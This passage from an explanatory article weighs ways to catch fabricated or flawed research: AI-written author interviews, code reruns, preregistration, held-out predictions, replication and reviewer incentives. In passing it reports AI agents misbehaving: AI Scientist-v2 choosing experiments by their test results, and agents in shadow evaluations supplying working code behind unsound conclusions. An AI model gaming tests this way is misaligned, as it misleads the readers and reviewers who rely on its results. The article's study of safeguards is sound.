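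The meetings also took a lot of time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, about three hours each, at a journal that relies on volunteers. From January 2027, TMLR will use an automated system, greCAPTCHA, to interview some submitting authors before full review.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Shah helped develop, in which an AI model reads a paper and a description of what the author contributed, then writes an exam. The questions might cover why the researchers chose a certain method or when it would fail. In a test, 31 researchers answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar one. They scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the others. A randomly chosen exam about a researcher's own paper would have a higher score than a randomly chosen exam about an unfamiliar one about 90%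 of the time.

At best, the system still misjudged about 20% of real authors. If 900 of 1,000 authors understood their papers, about 180 of them would fail. Payan and colleagues mainly blame the strict grading, which marked one researcher down on something that researcher had devised. They warn against treating a low score as proof of misconduct, and TMLR would be wise to have a person review every failure.

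An author can also prepare for the test. One participant had an AI model explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3, but another scored 50.6 after five minutes of preparation. Someone whose publication depended on the result would probably try harder than the participants, who received the unfamiliar paper one day before the test and had little reason to study it.

An interview can reveal that a person submitted a paper without understanding it, but a scientist who invented a trial's 120 patients could probably still explain the trial very well. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot verify that data are real.

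### Rerunning the code

Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the numbers in the paper. If no program ever produced them, this is usually obvious at once.

How much else a rerun shows depends on the field. In machine learning, the program often is the experiment, so a rerun repeats most of the work. Rerunning it from a different random starting point can also show whether the first result was lucky. In the invented drug trial, the program would only analyse a spreadsheet. An author could fill that spreadsheet with 120 made-up patients, and a rerun would still reproduce every reported figure.

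Rerunning an experiment repeats its mistakes. Running the AI Scientist's cross-validation program again would have reproduced its flawed experiment, and someone had to read the code to find the problem. The agents in the shadow evaluations supplied code that reproduced their results, but their conclusions were still unsound.

These checks can take anywhere from a few seconds for a statistical test to weeks on expensive processors for training a large model. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Hullman argues that conferences should run such checks themselves, with tools they have validated. This makes more sense than asking each reviewer to set up the same software, and it would let the conference measure how often its tools are wrong.

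### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

Suppose a study detects a real effect 80% of the time, while a useless treatment appears to work 5% of the time. A positive result from one planned test then has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the researchers can make 50 independent attempts and report only a success, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because even a useless treatment will usually appear to work at least once. Without a record of the plan, a reader can't tell whether the reported result came from one planned test or from many attempts.

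Preregistration takes little effort, but it can be faked. Researchers can do the study first and register the plan afterwards, or register a trial, never run it and invent the result they predicted. For studies that use a language model as a judge, TMLR suggests that researchers register their analysis for the next model before it is available, so they can't try several analyses on it and register the best one.

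Registered Reports go further, because a journal reviews the question and planned method before the results exist and promises to publish the study if the researchers follow the plan. This gives authors less reason to invent a positive finding, because a negative one will be published too. It also prevents reviewers from judging the methods more kindly because they like the results, as reviewers did in the experiments by Mahoney and by Emerson and colleagues.

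### Predictions on unseen data

A claim that something can be predicted can be tested more strictly if someone else withholds the answers. Suppose a paper reports that a blood test predicts which patients will recover with 70% accuracy. Another hospital sends the authors blood results from 100 new patients, half of whom recovered, without saying which. If the authors made the method up and have to guess, they will get at least 70 right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

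Results often get worse on data that the researchers did not choose or create. For example, the detector from the shadow evaluations did much worse on real changes to data than on artificial ones, so testing it on somebody else's data would have been more informative than the paper's comparison.

The answers have to stay secret, and the authors should get only one attempt or very few. If they can see their score and try again, they can keep the luckiest version, as AI Scientist-v2 did when it chose experiments by their test results. Somebody also has to collect and protect the new data. A successful prediction shows that the method works on patients like these, but not that the authors' explanation is right or that the data in the original paper were real.

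### Independent replication

In an independent replication, other researchers repeat the study with new data. This is usually the most expensive check, but for many claims it is the best, because the new data don't depend on anything the original authors wrote.

Suppose another hospital repeats the invented drug trial with 60 patients in each arm. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40%, the new trial has about a 67% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. If the drug does nothing, the chance is about 2.5%. A success is therefore about 27 times as likely if the drug works as if it does nothing. A failure is weaker evidence, because it is only about three times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it works. With 150 patients in each arm, the chance of detecting a real benefit rises to about 97%, and a failure becomes about 30 times as likely if the drug does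 nothing. A convincing refutation may therefore need a much larger study than the one it refutes.

Replication tests whether a claim is true, not whether the original study took place. Suppose a paper reports that a drug doubled recovery in a trial that never happened, and a second hospital then runs a real trial. If the drug does happen to double recovery, the second trial would probably succeed. Doctors would have good evidence for using the drug, but all of it would come from the second hospital. An investigator who wanted to know whether the first trial was real would still have to ask for its records.

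The replication also has to be independent, because two AI agents that share a model and faulty code may make the same mistake.

Since nobody can replicate everything, Liu and colleagues propose paying people who reproduce a result, refute it or document a correction. They would also use forecasters to help decide which claims most need checking, citing evidence that prediction markets have given useful information about which studies replicate. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme, and it might favour claims that are easy to check over more important ones.

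### Which checks can be faked, and who pays?

| Check | How someone could fake a pass | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| References | Cite real papers that don't support the claim | The journal |
| Code, data and logs | Invent data or edit the logs | Authors and the journal |
| Interview | Study the paper | Editors and authors |
| Rerun | Supply working code with invented data | The journal |
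| Preregistration | Register afterwards, or invent the planned result | Authors |
| Unseen data | Obtain the secret answers | Whoever collects the data |
| Replication | Collude with the other team | Funders and other laboratories |

A check is harder to fake when the authors don't control all the evidence, because anyone who invents a result then has to persuade or deceive somebody else as well. An author can edit a log on a personal computer, but would find it much harder to change one that a computing provider recorded and sent directly to the journal. Likewise, a hospital's treatment records are better evidence than the author's spreadsheet.

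Much of the work of checking falls on people who gain little from it. A volunteer reviewer who spends a day examining code helps every future reader, but usually gets the same credit as one who skims the paper. Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show how this problem can persist. In the model, authors choose between low-effort papers designed to pass review and riskier exploratory research, while reviewers choose between shortcuts and careful assessment.

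In their example, an author gains 1 from acceptance and loses 0.1 by producing an easy paper or 0.2 by producing an exploratory one. Reviewers who take shortcuts accept 65% of easy papers and 45% of exploratory ones, while careful reviewers accept 45% and 65%. If every reviewer takes shortcuts, an easy paper is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 on average and an exploratory one 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. For exploratory work to be worth more, the journal would have to arrange careful outside audits of more than 75% of submissions.

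Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so a real journal might need far fewer audits. In the model, authors who fail an audit lose only that paper's acceptance. With a heavier penalty, such as arXiv's one-year ban, occasional audits could be enough to deter authors from inventing results, provided that honest authors rarely fail them.
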